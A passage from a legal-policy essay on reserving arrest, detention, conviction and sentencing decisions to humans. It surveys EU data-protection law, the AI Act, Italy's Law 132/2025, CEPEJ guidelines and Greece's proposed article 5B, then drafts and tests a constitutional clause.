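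The case arose under the GDPR, which generally does not govern criminal justice. But the directive's wording is very similar, so a court could well apply the same reasoning to a risk score or a face match. If the prosecutors who approved the warrant request for Robert Dillon had drawn strongly on the 93 percent match, their signatures would then not be enough to make the decision a human one.

The test depends on evidence about what users of a score usually do. In the SCHUFA case, the German court reported that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The risk scores studied in Virginia and Dane County would probably fail this test, since judges in Virginia often departed from the scores and those in Dane County made little overall difference. That would not help someone like Paul Zilly in Wisconsin, whose judge gave the score great weight even if other judges did not. A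 court could examine the individual case, but it would again have to rely on the judge's own account.

A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman whom a phone company had refused a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. She was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the program had used her data. Rödl's *France* reports that a complex formula is not enough, because the purpose is to let people contest the result. This right also comes from the GDPR. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec set out the French list of what people may ask the police to disclose, which includes the data and its origin but not a program's reasoning. The 1978 law had given people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

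EU countries compare air passengers' booking data with police databases and preset criteria to find terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court required a human to review every match individually. It also excluded self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review, reasoning that reviewers cannot properly check a match if they cannot find out why the program produced it. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers cleared at least five of every six people whom the automated checks flagged, which is good evidence that human review can work. However, those reviewers had a separate job of checking matches and could compare a passenger's details with the records, while a judge who sees only a risk score has much less to check.

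### The AI Act's bans and postponed duties

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Police in Milan, for example, may not use a program that rates a man's chance of robbing a bank from his age, debts and neighbourhood alone. After a robbery, they may use a program to help them assess whether he was involved, if their suspicion already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime, such as his fingerprint on the counter.

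The word "solely" leaves much outside the ban. In 2008, police in Milan began using a program now called Delia, which links robberies to the same offender and predicts where and when the next will happen. According to AI Justice Atlas' *Italy* (2026), Delia's inputs include suspects' ethnicity and accent as well as weapons and escape routes. The ban probably does not cover Delia, because the program starts from crimes that have already happened. A COMPAS score for a convicted offender is harder to classify. The Act treats predictions of reoffending as lawful but high-risk if they do not rest solely on profiling, and lawyers could argue about whether adding a person's convictions to the formula is enough to meet that condition.

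The Act also lets police use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or a suspect in certain serious crimes, and they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority. Even then, they may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. This rule would not have helped Dillon, Angela Lipps or Kimberlee Williams, because investigators searched for their faces days or months after the crime. A similar rule covers such later searches, but it is in the part of the Act on high-risk systems, which is not yet in force. An app like Mobile Fortify might fall outside both rules, because the Act's preamble preserves the power of police and immigration officers to use databases to identify people who cannot prove who they are during an identity check.

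High-risk systems include those that assess the reliability of evidence and those that help judges interpret the facts and the law. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed them, and they now apply to police and court systems from 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Developers will then have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Police forces and courts will have to assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, though a member state may exempt the police by law if it considers this requirement disproportionate. A second reviewer might not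 help much in cases like Dillon's, where the program has already picked out a lookalike.

These duties allow a human to disagree but do not require a judge to decide the case afresh. The preamble states that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble guides interpretation without creating a duty of its own.

Each country chooses its supervisors. In France, the CNIL will oversee police systems, while the highest courts and the Court of Auditors will oversee the systems that courts use, according to AI Justice Atlas' *France* (2026).

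### What Italy keeps for the magistrate

When Italian courts and prosecutors use AI, article 15 of Law 132/2025, of 23 September 2025, leaves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. In Italian law, a "measure" can be a judgment, a detention order or a prosecutor's order to hold a suspect.

Unlike the French rule, the provision applies whether or not a program evaluates personality. It also applies whether or not the program's output is the only basis for a decision, and it lacks the directive's exception for automation that a law permits. A later statute could still repeal the provision.

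Gianluca Grasso, a judge of Italy's Court of Cassation, reads the country's 2025 act as banning any use of AI to interpret the law, assess evidence or write legal reasoning. In AI Justice Atlas, he says this leaves AI mainly administrative and organisational work. The text is less clear, because it reserves *decisions* to the magistrate, and a judge who asks a program for possible interpretations and then chooses one has arguably made the decision. Courts in Genoa and Pisa have worked with a university on a tool that shows judges how earlier courts ruled in similar cases, so they can check a new decision for consistency. Such a tool looks doubtful on Grasso's reading, but would be allowed on the more permissive one as long as the judge makes the decision.

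Article 15 does not specify what happens to a judgment that breaches it. A convicted defendant would have to persuade an appeal court that the breach makes the judgment invalid, which the defendant in Chubut failed to do. The justice ministry has more control in advance, because it decides which tools courts may use. The government must also adopt decrees to align Italian law with the AI Act, but these were still drafts in June 2026.

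The law is again weakest on arrest. Italian police can arrest someone caught committing a crime without first asking a prosecutor or judge. Police officers are not magistrates, so if an officer in Milan arrested Dunn because a program had identified him, article 15 would apply only when a magistrate reviewed the arrest. The directive would apply immediately, but only if no human had a meaningful part in the decision. Italy's data protection authority has been more effective here than the rules on judging. It found a live facial recognition system for the police unlawful, and in June 2026 the system was still inactive.

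### The Council of Europe's guidelines

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries, has reached a position close to Italy's. In December 2025, its expert body on the efficiency of courts, CEPEJ, adopted the non-binding *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*, which advise courts not to delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence. The guidelines responded to a practice that was already common. In a survey that October, 46 percent of the 33 respondents reported that courts used generative AI, though none reported using it to estimate the outcome of a case.

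Several of the guidelines' recommendations address pressure on the judge, which the four laws mostly don't. Under the guidelines, an AI output should never bind judges, and they should be able to opt out of receiving suggestions. Developers should not make the models as persuasive as possible. Judges should not have to justify departing from an AI output, whereas in China they reportedly must explain why they rejected the software's advice. But the guidelines don't require reasons for agreeing with the software either, so a tired judge can still sign whatever it suggests.

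The guidelines are less consistent on liberty. One passage requires "full human judicial intervention" in cases that may lead to detention and limits AI to technical support. Another calls for human review of AI recommendations that affect liberty, which assumes that courts will receive such recommendations. The same passage favours systems that promote alternatives to imprisonment. That aim may be humane, and it resembles the idea that a face match may be used to free someone but not to hold them, but it means building a preference about punishment into a tool that is supposed to leave the choice to the judge.

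### An alibi that nobody weighed

Suppose Dunn stands trial for robbery in Milan, and his brother testifies that they were at home together at the time. A program analyses the testimony and classifies the brother as unreliable. The judge accepts this without considering whether the brother was telling the truth, then spends two days deciding whether the remaining evidence proves guilt and how long the sentence should be.

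The directive allows this, because a human clearly had a meaningful part in the conviction. The French rule probably would too, since the program evaluated a witness's testimony and not Dunn's personality. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the program would be a high-risk system, and a court could use it under oversight. Only Italy's law forbids what the judge did, because article 15 reserves the assessment of evidence to the judge as well as the final judgment. A ban on full automation is satisfied if a human decided something that mattered, but a reservation of judgment applies to each part of the reasoning, so a judge who delegates one part cannot make up for it by working hard on another.

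A drawback of this strictness is that an Italian magistrate may consult a program's prediction of whether a defendant will flee but not simply adopt it, even if the program predicts flight better than judges do, as the New York bail study suggests.

Breaches of either kind of rule are hard to discover. As in Chubut, judges' deliberations are secret, and the judge in Milan can write that the brother hesitated and contradicted himself without having noticed either. The Defender of Rights (2025), France's public ombudsman, received few complaints about automated decisions by public services. It explained that people cannot directly see that a decision was automated, so they complain about the result instead.

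CEPEJ's guidelines would give the parties a right to know which parts of a decision AI had assisted. Dunn's lawyer could then ask on appeal whether the judge had done the weighing but, as in the Colombian case, disclosure would not settle that question. Even an honest judge may not know, because seeing a conclusion beforehand can affect how the judge hears the testimony.

The AI Act may eventually produce some evidence, because it requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically. Depending on what a system records, a log might show that the judge opened the program's assessment before the brother had finished testifying, or approved it within seconds. The Act requires courts to keep these logs for only six months unless another law sets a different period, and a criminal appeal can easily take longer.

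## Writing the limit into a constitution

An ordinary majority can repeal Virginia's statute or article 15 of Italy's law. Only entrenchment can protect a decision reserved for humans from that majority. Greece may soon have a constitutional clause on AI, but the clause does not reserve any decision for humans.

### Greece's proposed article 5B

In February 2026 Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis announced plans to revise the Greek constitution. *Greece is revising its constitution* (Mareta, 2026) reports that the plans also cover private universities and civil servants' job security. The AI provision would be a new single-sentence article, 5B. The translation in The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* begins "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". The rest of the sentence adds only that this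 should reduce AI's risks and make use of its advantages.

Two successive parliaments must agree to a revision, with an election in between. The Press Project explains that a proposal with 180 of the 300 votes in the first parliament needs only 151 in the second, while one with at least 151 but fewer than 180 in the first needs 180 in the second. On 16 September 2026 article 5B won 161 votes, with 95 against and 37 "present", according to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). It therefore needs 180 votes in the next parliament, which Greeks must elect by the summer of 2027. Members who voted "present" took no position for now, so their parties might still supply the extra votes needed.

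Much of the criticism concerns the revision as a whole. Mareta objects that the governing party, New Democracy, is writing its own programme into the constitution with help from far-right independents. Enikos' *Παυλόπουλος* (2026) reports that Prokopis Pavlopoulos, a former president, called the government's proposal superfluous and dangerous. On the AI article itself, the columnist Παλληκάρης (2026) complained in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* of a rushed debate without any consensus.

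Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council think tank warned in To Vima that a vague mention of AI would be hollow symbolism. He wants enforceable duties, including a way to contest decisions and a rule that automation must not override human judgment in life-altering decisions. Article 5B contains neither, and it places its one duty on artificial intelligence, which nobody can take to court, rather than on a minister or a police force.

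If a Greek government let a program order detention before trial, a defence lawyer could argue that the program threatens individual freedom. The government could reply, citing the New York bail study, that the program would jail fewer people, which serves freedom and uses AI's advantages. Article 5B gives a court little help in choosing between these arguments. The existing article 6 helps more, because it forbids arrest or detention without a reasoned judicial warrant unless the police catch someone in the act. The protection article 6 offers here depends on whether "judicial" implies a human.

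Evripidis Stylianidis, who presented the article for New Democracy, told a parliamentary committee that he did not expect one provision to be enough, but that lawmakers, officials and courts needed a direction, according to Enikos' *Επιτροπή Αναθεώρησης Συντάγματος* (2026). He also suggested an independent authority to receive complaints about AI, which would have provided some remedy, but the wording that parliament voted on does not include it.

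### Principles in Bremen and Chile

Article 12 of Bremen's 1947 constitution opens with a similar principle, that human beings stand higher than technology and machines. The article's heading in the official edition, the Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Landesverfassung der Freien Hansestadt Bremen* (2018), refers to protecting people against technology and to data protection. To protect human personality and communal life, the article also allows the legislature to pass laws that supervise, restrict or ban the use of inventions, but it doesn't require the legislature to do so.

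Zaradkiewicz cites academic writing about the opening sentence but no judgment, so it is unclear whether any court has decided a case on it. The principle could do little for a defendant anyway, because criminal procedure in Germany is federal law, which overrides a state constitution. It might matter more for Bremen's police, whose powers come partly from state law. The worry about automated justice is nearly as old as the principle. In 1969 the legal historian Franz Wieacker warned of "statistical justice without the effort involved in making personal decisions".

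A broad principle can have effects if courts can tie it to more specific provisions. In 2021 Chile added to its constitution that scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also told the legislature to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The amendment specifically mentioned the kind of data Girardi wanted to protect, and another article of the constitution already let individuals bring this type of claim. A Greek detainee would not get either advantage from article 5B.

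A constitutional amendment about AI need not concern state power. *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a proposal, introduced by Minnesota senators in March 2026, to ask voters whether the state constitution should say that AI has no right to free speech. Its sponsors were thinking of chatbot companies that claim free-speech protection in court. The amendment would not stop a police department from running an automated arrest program.

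### Which decisions, and what the human must do

A principle may cover machines that its drafters never imagined, but officials can't tell from it what they must stop doing. A list is clearer, but it doesn't cover anything its drafters omitted, as Virginia's legislature omitted arrest.

The AI Guardrails Act, a bill from US Senator Elissa Slotkin, would bar the Defense Department from using AI for three purposes: launching or detonating nuclear weapons, carrying out domestic mass surveillance, and operating lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. It doesn't cover arrest or sentencing, and even if it passed, a later Congress could repeal it. But a constitution could borrow the reasoning from the summary in the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act*, which argues that some decisions must remain under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision ...".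 A limit based on that reason, unlike one based on machines' errors, would remain justified even if a machine were proven to decide better.

The bill's three limits also differ in strength. According to its summary, the bill leaves a nuclear launch solely to the President and bans domestic mass surveillance with AI. For autonomous weapons, it requires only human "involvement", the same word that weakened Virginia's statute.

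Limits on automated arrest and punishment usually require that a decision be either "not solely by a machine" or "made by a human". An official can satisfy the first wording by adding one minor reason to the program's output. The second is stricter, but a court may decide that whoever signed the order made the decision. *Constitutional Amendment I*, a private draft with no official standing from the online newsletter janewandersreflections, is meant to close these loopholes. It would forbid American courts to delegate "judgment, decision-making authority, or moral responsibility" to an automated system, and would allow AI only to assist. Like Italy's law, it therefore covers the reasoning as well as the result. But it applies only to judges, so police officers, jurors and governors could still delegate.

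A drafter could instead require that a human official look at the evidence and be free to disagree with the program. A court can find out whether the official had the file, how long it was open and whether a policy punished disagreement, although no wording can make the official think about the evidence.

### Arrest, consent and release

If a judge had to approve every arrest, police could not seize a robber running out of a bank. Article 6 of the Greek constitution deals with this by exempting people caught in the act. Another solution is to let police arrest first and bring the person before a human judge soon afterwards. That would be enough to correct mistakes, but it would not preserve the possibility of human refusal, because a government could send machines to seize its opponents and hold them for two days before any human had to agree. To preserve that possibility, a clause must require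 both a human decision before the arrest, which a police officer can make, and a judge's review afterwards.

What counts as detention is less obvious when machines control doors. Suppose an automatic passport gate stays shut because a traveller's face matches that of a wanted person. The machine has detained her if the gate also locks behind her, but not if she can walk back and wait for an officer.

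A jailed defendant might agree to let a program decide his case only to get out sooner, and he cannot waive the protection that human judges give other people. The case for allowing a waiver is much weaker if the program may release him but not detain him. He can then get a quick answer without giving up anything, because he still sees the judge if the program does not release him.

A rule that machines may release people but never detain them would limit the benefits of using them. To jail about 42 percent fewer people with no more missed court dates, the program in the New York study would have had to jail some people whom the judges released, as well as release many whom they jailed. A program that can only add to the judges' releases would still reduce the number of people in jail, but it cannot reduce missed court dates and will probably increase them somewhat.

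Judges might also behave differently. Suppose police arrest 100 people and the program releases 60. The judge sees the other 40 and knows that a program with a good record did not release them. She may jail people she would have freed if she had seen all 100, and the program will in effect have detained them. Courts could reduce this danger by sending her some cases at random before the program processes them, so that she cannot tell whether the program has already assessed a defendant.

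Release can also be an abuse of power. A government that controls the program could have it free party members who beat up journalists. Prosecutors and victims should therefore be able to ask a human judge to reconsider a release, as long as the released person stays free until the judge decides.

### What follows from a breach

The private draft relies on punishing judges. Judges who hand over their judgment to a program, or who conceal responsibility for a decision, could face discipline, removal or impeachment, even without bad intent. The draft gives the prisoner no remedy, so a prisoner could still have to serve the sentence after the judge is removed.

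It might also encourage the delegation it is meant to prevent. Judges would have to acknowledge the foreseeable consequences of their rulings, and could lose office for going ahead "in the face of foreseeable harm" while evading accountability. Suppose a program rates a defendant as high risk, the judge releases him and he attacks someone. The score makes the attack look foreseeable, so the judge's opponents have an argument for removal. If the judge instead jails a harmless man, nobody could ever show that he was harmless, so a cautious judge would follow the score. The draft adds that judicial independence does not protect "abdication of duty", a broad phrase that a legislature could use against judges it dislikes.

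Remedies for the person affected are safer. A court can annul the decision and have another human decide the case again. The defendant in Chubut could not get this remedy, because the province's highest court required proof of concrete harm and the judge's deliberations were secret. A clause that leaves the burden of proof on the defendant will probably fail in the same way. A new decision is also better than automatic release, which could free a murderer because the judge neglected the work.

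### A one-sentence clause and four tests

The shortest plausible clause would read:

> Only humans may decide to arrest, detain, convict, sentence or execute a person.

It is clearer than Greece's article 5B and would stop a program from issuing detention orders by itself, but it falls short in four situations based on the earlier cases.

A clause that only requires a human to decide would be satisfied even if a judge took forty seconds to sign an application like the one against Robert Dillon, which relied on a face match and left out the licence plate records. The clause should also require the judge to consider the evidence personally. That alone would not have helped Dillon, because a judge can only consider what the police provide, so the police must also disclose what they know in the suspect's favour.

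Careful reading would take each judge little extra time. Seven more minutes on each of the 33,465 applications in the Utah study would have added about 3,900 hours in total. That is about eleven hours a year for each of the nearly 120 judges over almost three years.

**A policy of deferring to an app.** An immigration officer believes a woman's birth certificate but arrests her because agency policy treats a face match as definitive. A human made the arrest, so it again satisfies the one-sentence clause. Requiring that officers be free to reject a match makes the policy unlawful. Punishing officers who reject one would have nearly the same effect as the policy, so the clause must forbid that too. An agency could still discipline an officer for releasing someone carelessly, but not merely for disagreeing with the app.

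A court might read "arrest" as covering only criminal cases, so the clause should apply to arrest and detention for any purpose, including deportation. It should also require officials to bring the detainee before an independent judge who has the power to order release. Under such a clause, the Florida judge who found Juan Carlos Lopez-Gomez's birth certificate authentic could have released him. This would be a large and expensive change to American immigration detention. The clause must also specify who can sue, because a court may refuse to hear people who cannot prove that agents will scan them again.

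Suppose a magistrate sees a recommended sentence of nine months on the courtroom screen and imposes it. She heard the guilty plea and was free to choose another figure. She may have considered the case and agreed, or just copied the number. Readers of her written reasons won't be able to tell which, particularly if a chatbot can draft them.

The clause could put the burden of proof on the state and require it to rely on records made at the time. A statement like Judge Horne's, that he would have given Eric Loomis the same sentence anyway, would not be enough. A provisional sentence that the magistrate entered before seeing the recommendation would be good evidence. The constitution need not prescribe that method. A legislature can require it by statute and replace it if a better one turns up.

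Suppose twelve jurors hear all the evidence, learn that a program recommends death, and vote for death. They considered the case and were free to disagree, which satisfies every addition so far. But the recommendation may have made the choice easier for them in the way Justice Marshall feared in *Caldwell*. Records cannot show whether it did, because jurors deliberate in secret. The only dependable protection is to keep the recommendation out of the courtroom.

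The ban must also cover recommendations of a life sentence. If defence lawyers could show the jury such a recommendation, jurors would soon learn to suspect that the program had recommended death whenever they weren't shown one. Banning both kinds of recommendation would disrupt little, since no court is publicly known to use such a program.

### The clause after revision

With these changes, the clause becomes:

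> 1. Only humans may decide to arrest or detain a person for any purpose, to convict or sentence a person, or to let an execution go ahead.
> 2. Those who decide must personally consider the evidence and must be free to reject the output of any automated system. No authority may order them to accept it or punish them for rejecting it.
> 3. The authorities must give those who decide the important evidence on both sides, and must tell the person concerned about any automated output in the case in time to answer it in court.
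> 4. Within 48 hours, anyone arrested or detained must come before an independent human judge who has the power to order release.
> 5. No one may show a sentencer an automated recommendation for or against death.
> 6. If those who decided had an automated output before them, the state must prove from records made at the time that they complied with this article. Otherwise a court must annul the decision, and other humans must decide again.
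> 7. Anyone subject to such a decision, or likely to be, may ask a court to enforce this article. No one may waive it.
> 8. A statute may let an automated system release a person or shorten a sentence, if a human judge can review the result.

Refusing clemency counts as letting an execution go ahead, so a governor could not delegate that refusal to a program. A statute could still allow a program to shorten sentences.

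The revised clause has weaknesses that better wording would not fully fix. A judge can leave a file open on the screen for an hour without reading it. Police officers on the street keep few records of their reasoning, although body cameras help. In Texas, where jurors must say whether a murderer would be dangerous in the future, a risk score of 30 percent is close to a recommendation, and courts would have to decide whether the ban covers it.

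The phrase "automated output" is also broad. It includes breath tests and fingerprint searches, so the state would have to keep and produce records in a large share of criminal cases. A statute could exempt simple measuring devices, but a police force might then describe its face-matching program as a device that measures similarity. A definition narrow enough to avoid the expense of keeping so many records would probably exclude some of the systems that matter most. Still, that expense is a reason to limit the burden of proof to outputs that identify a suspect, predict conduct or recommend a decision.

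The clause is also much longer than article 5B. Length is a smaller objection in Greece, whose constitution already regulates many subjects in detail, than in the United States. A short American amendment might keep the first two rules and the remedy, and leave the rest to courts and Congress. The result would then depend more on judges, who would be deciding how closely to examine their colleagues' work.

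### For and against entrenchment

The main reason to put the clause in a constitution is that the governments most likely to abuse automated force are also the most likely to repeal a statute against it. Lesser protections have been easy to lose. The Department of Homeland Security's rule against relying on facial recognition alone had disappeared by early 2025, according to the Illinois lawsuit. Virginia's legislature unanimously gave up its ban on relying on the technology alone, on a day crowded with other votes. Removing a constitutional clause would take an amendment approved by two parliaments, or by 38 states, which gives opponents time to notice.

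Another reason to adopt the limit early is that a rule requiring human police officers and judges is relatively easy to obey while they still do the work. After a state has replaced most of them, obeying the rule would mean recruiting and training thousands of people, which a government could plausibly call impossible.

But a constitution can also preserve a mistake. The Greek constitution forbids a new revision for five years after the last one. If Greece adopted a badly worded clause in 2027, it could not correct the text until 2032, and would then need two parliaments again. The United States has amended its constitution only 27 times, most recently in 1992. Beliefs about what machines can do have changed much faster. A clause written in 2015 would probably have covered risk scores but not programs that write a judge's reasons.

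Suppose a future program would wrongly detain 50 people a year in a city where judges wrongly detain 100. If the constitution let only judges decide, about 50 more people would be wrongly detained for each year that an amendment was delayed. The rule that a program may release people would reduce this number considerably, because the program could free many of those whom only the judges would have jailed. But it still could not detain a dangerous person whom a judge mistakenly let go. Much of the harm from being wrong about machines would then fall on the victims of crimes that better predictions would have prevented. Anyone who supports the clause has to accept that harm, which is easier to do for executions and long sentences than for bail.

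An entrenched limit also protects people only if courts enforce it. Greek courts must refuse to apply any statute that conflicts with the constitution, so even a local trial judge could disregard an unconstitutional law on automated detention. Another proposal that New Democracy circulated in 2026 might weaken this safeguard. According to The Press Project, it would let the cabinet ask a special court of nine judges to review a bill after parliament passes it but before it becomes law. If the special court found the bill constitutional, that finding would bind the other courts once the bill became law. A government could therefore obtain approval for a detention program based on the bill's text, and trial judges might then have to apply the law even after defendants had shown that nobody was actually reading the files.

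A strong enough government can also change the constitution itself. Hungary's Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in four elections in a row from 2010, which was enough to amend the constitution without any other party. Entrenchment works best against a government that still obeys court rulings and whose majority is too small to amend the constitution. Such governments are common, and an ordinary statute gives little protection against them.

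A constitution could make some parts of the clause easier to change than others. It might let parliament, by a two-thirds vote, allow a program to decide bail for a fixed, renewable period if published tests showed that the program wrongly detained fewer people than judges did. A supermajority could abuse this power, so it should not extend to arrest, where a human's ability to refuse matters most, or to executions, where no test can show which decisions were right.
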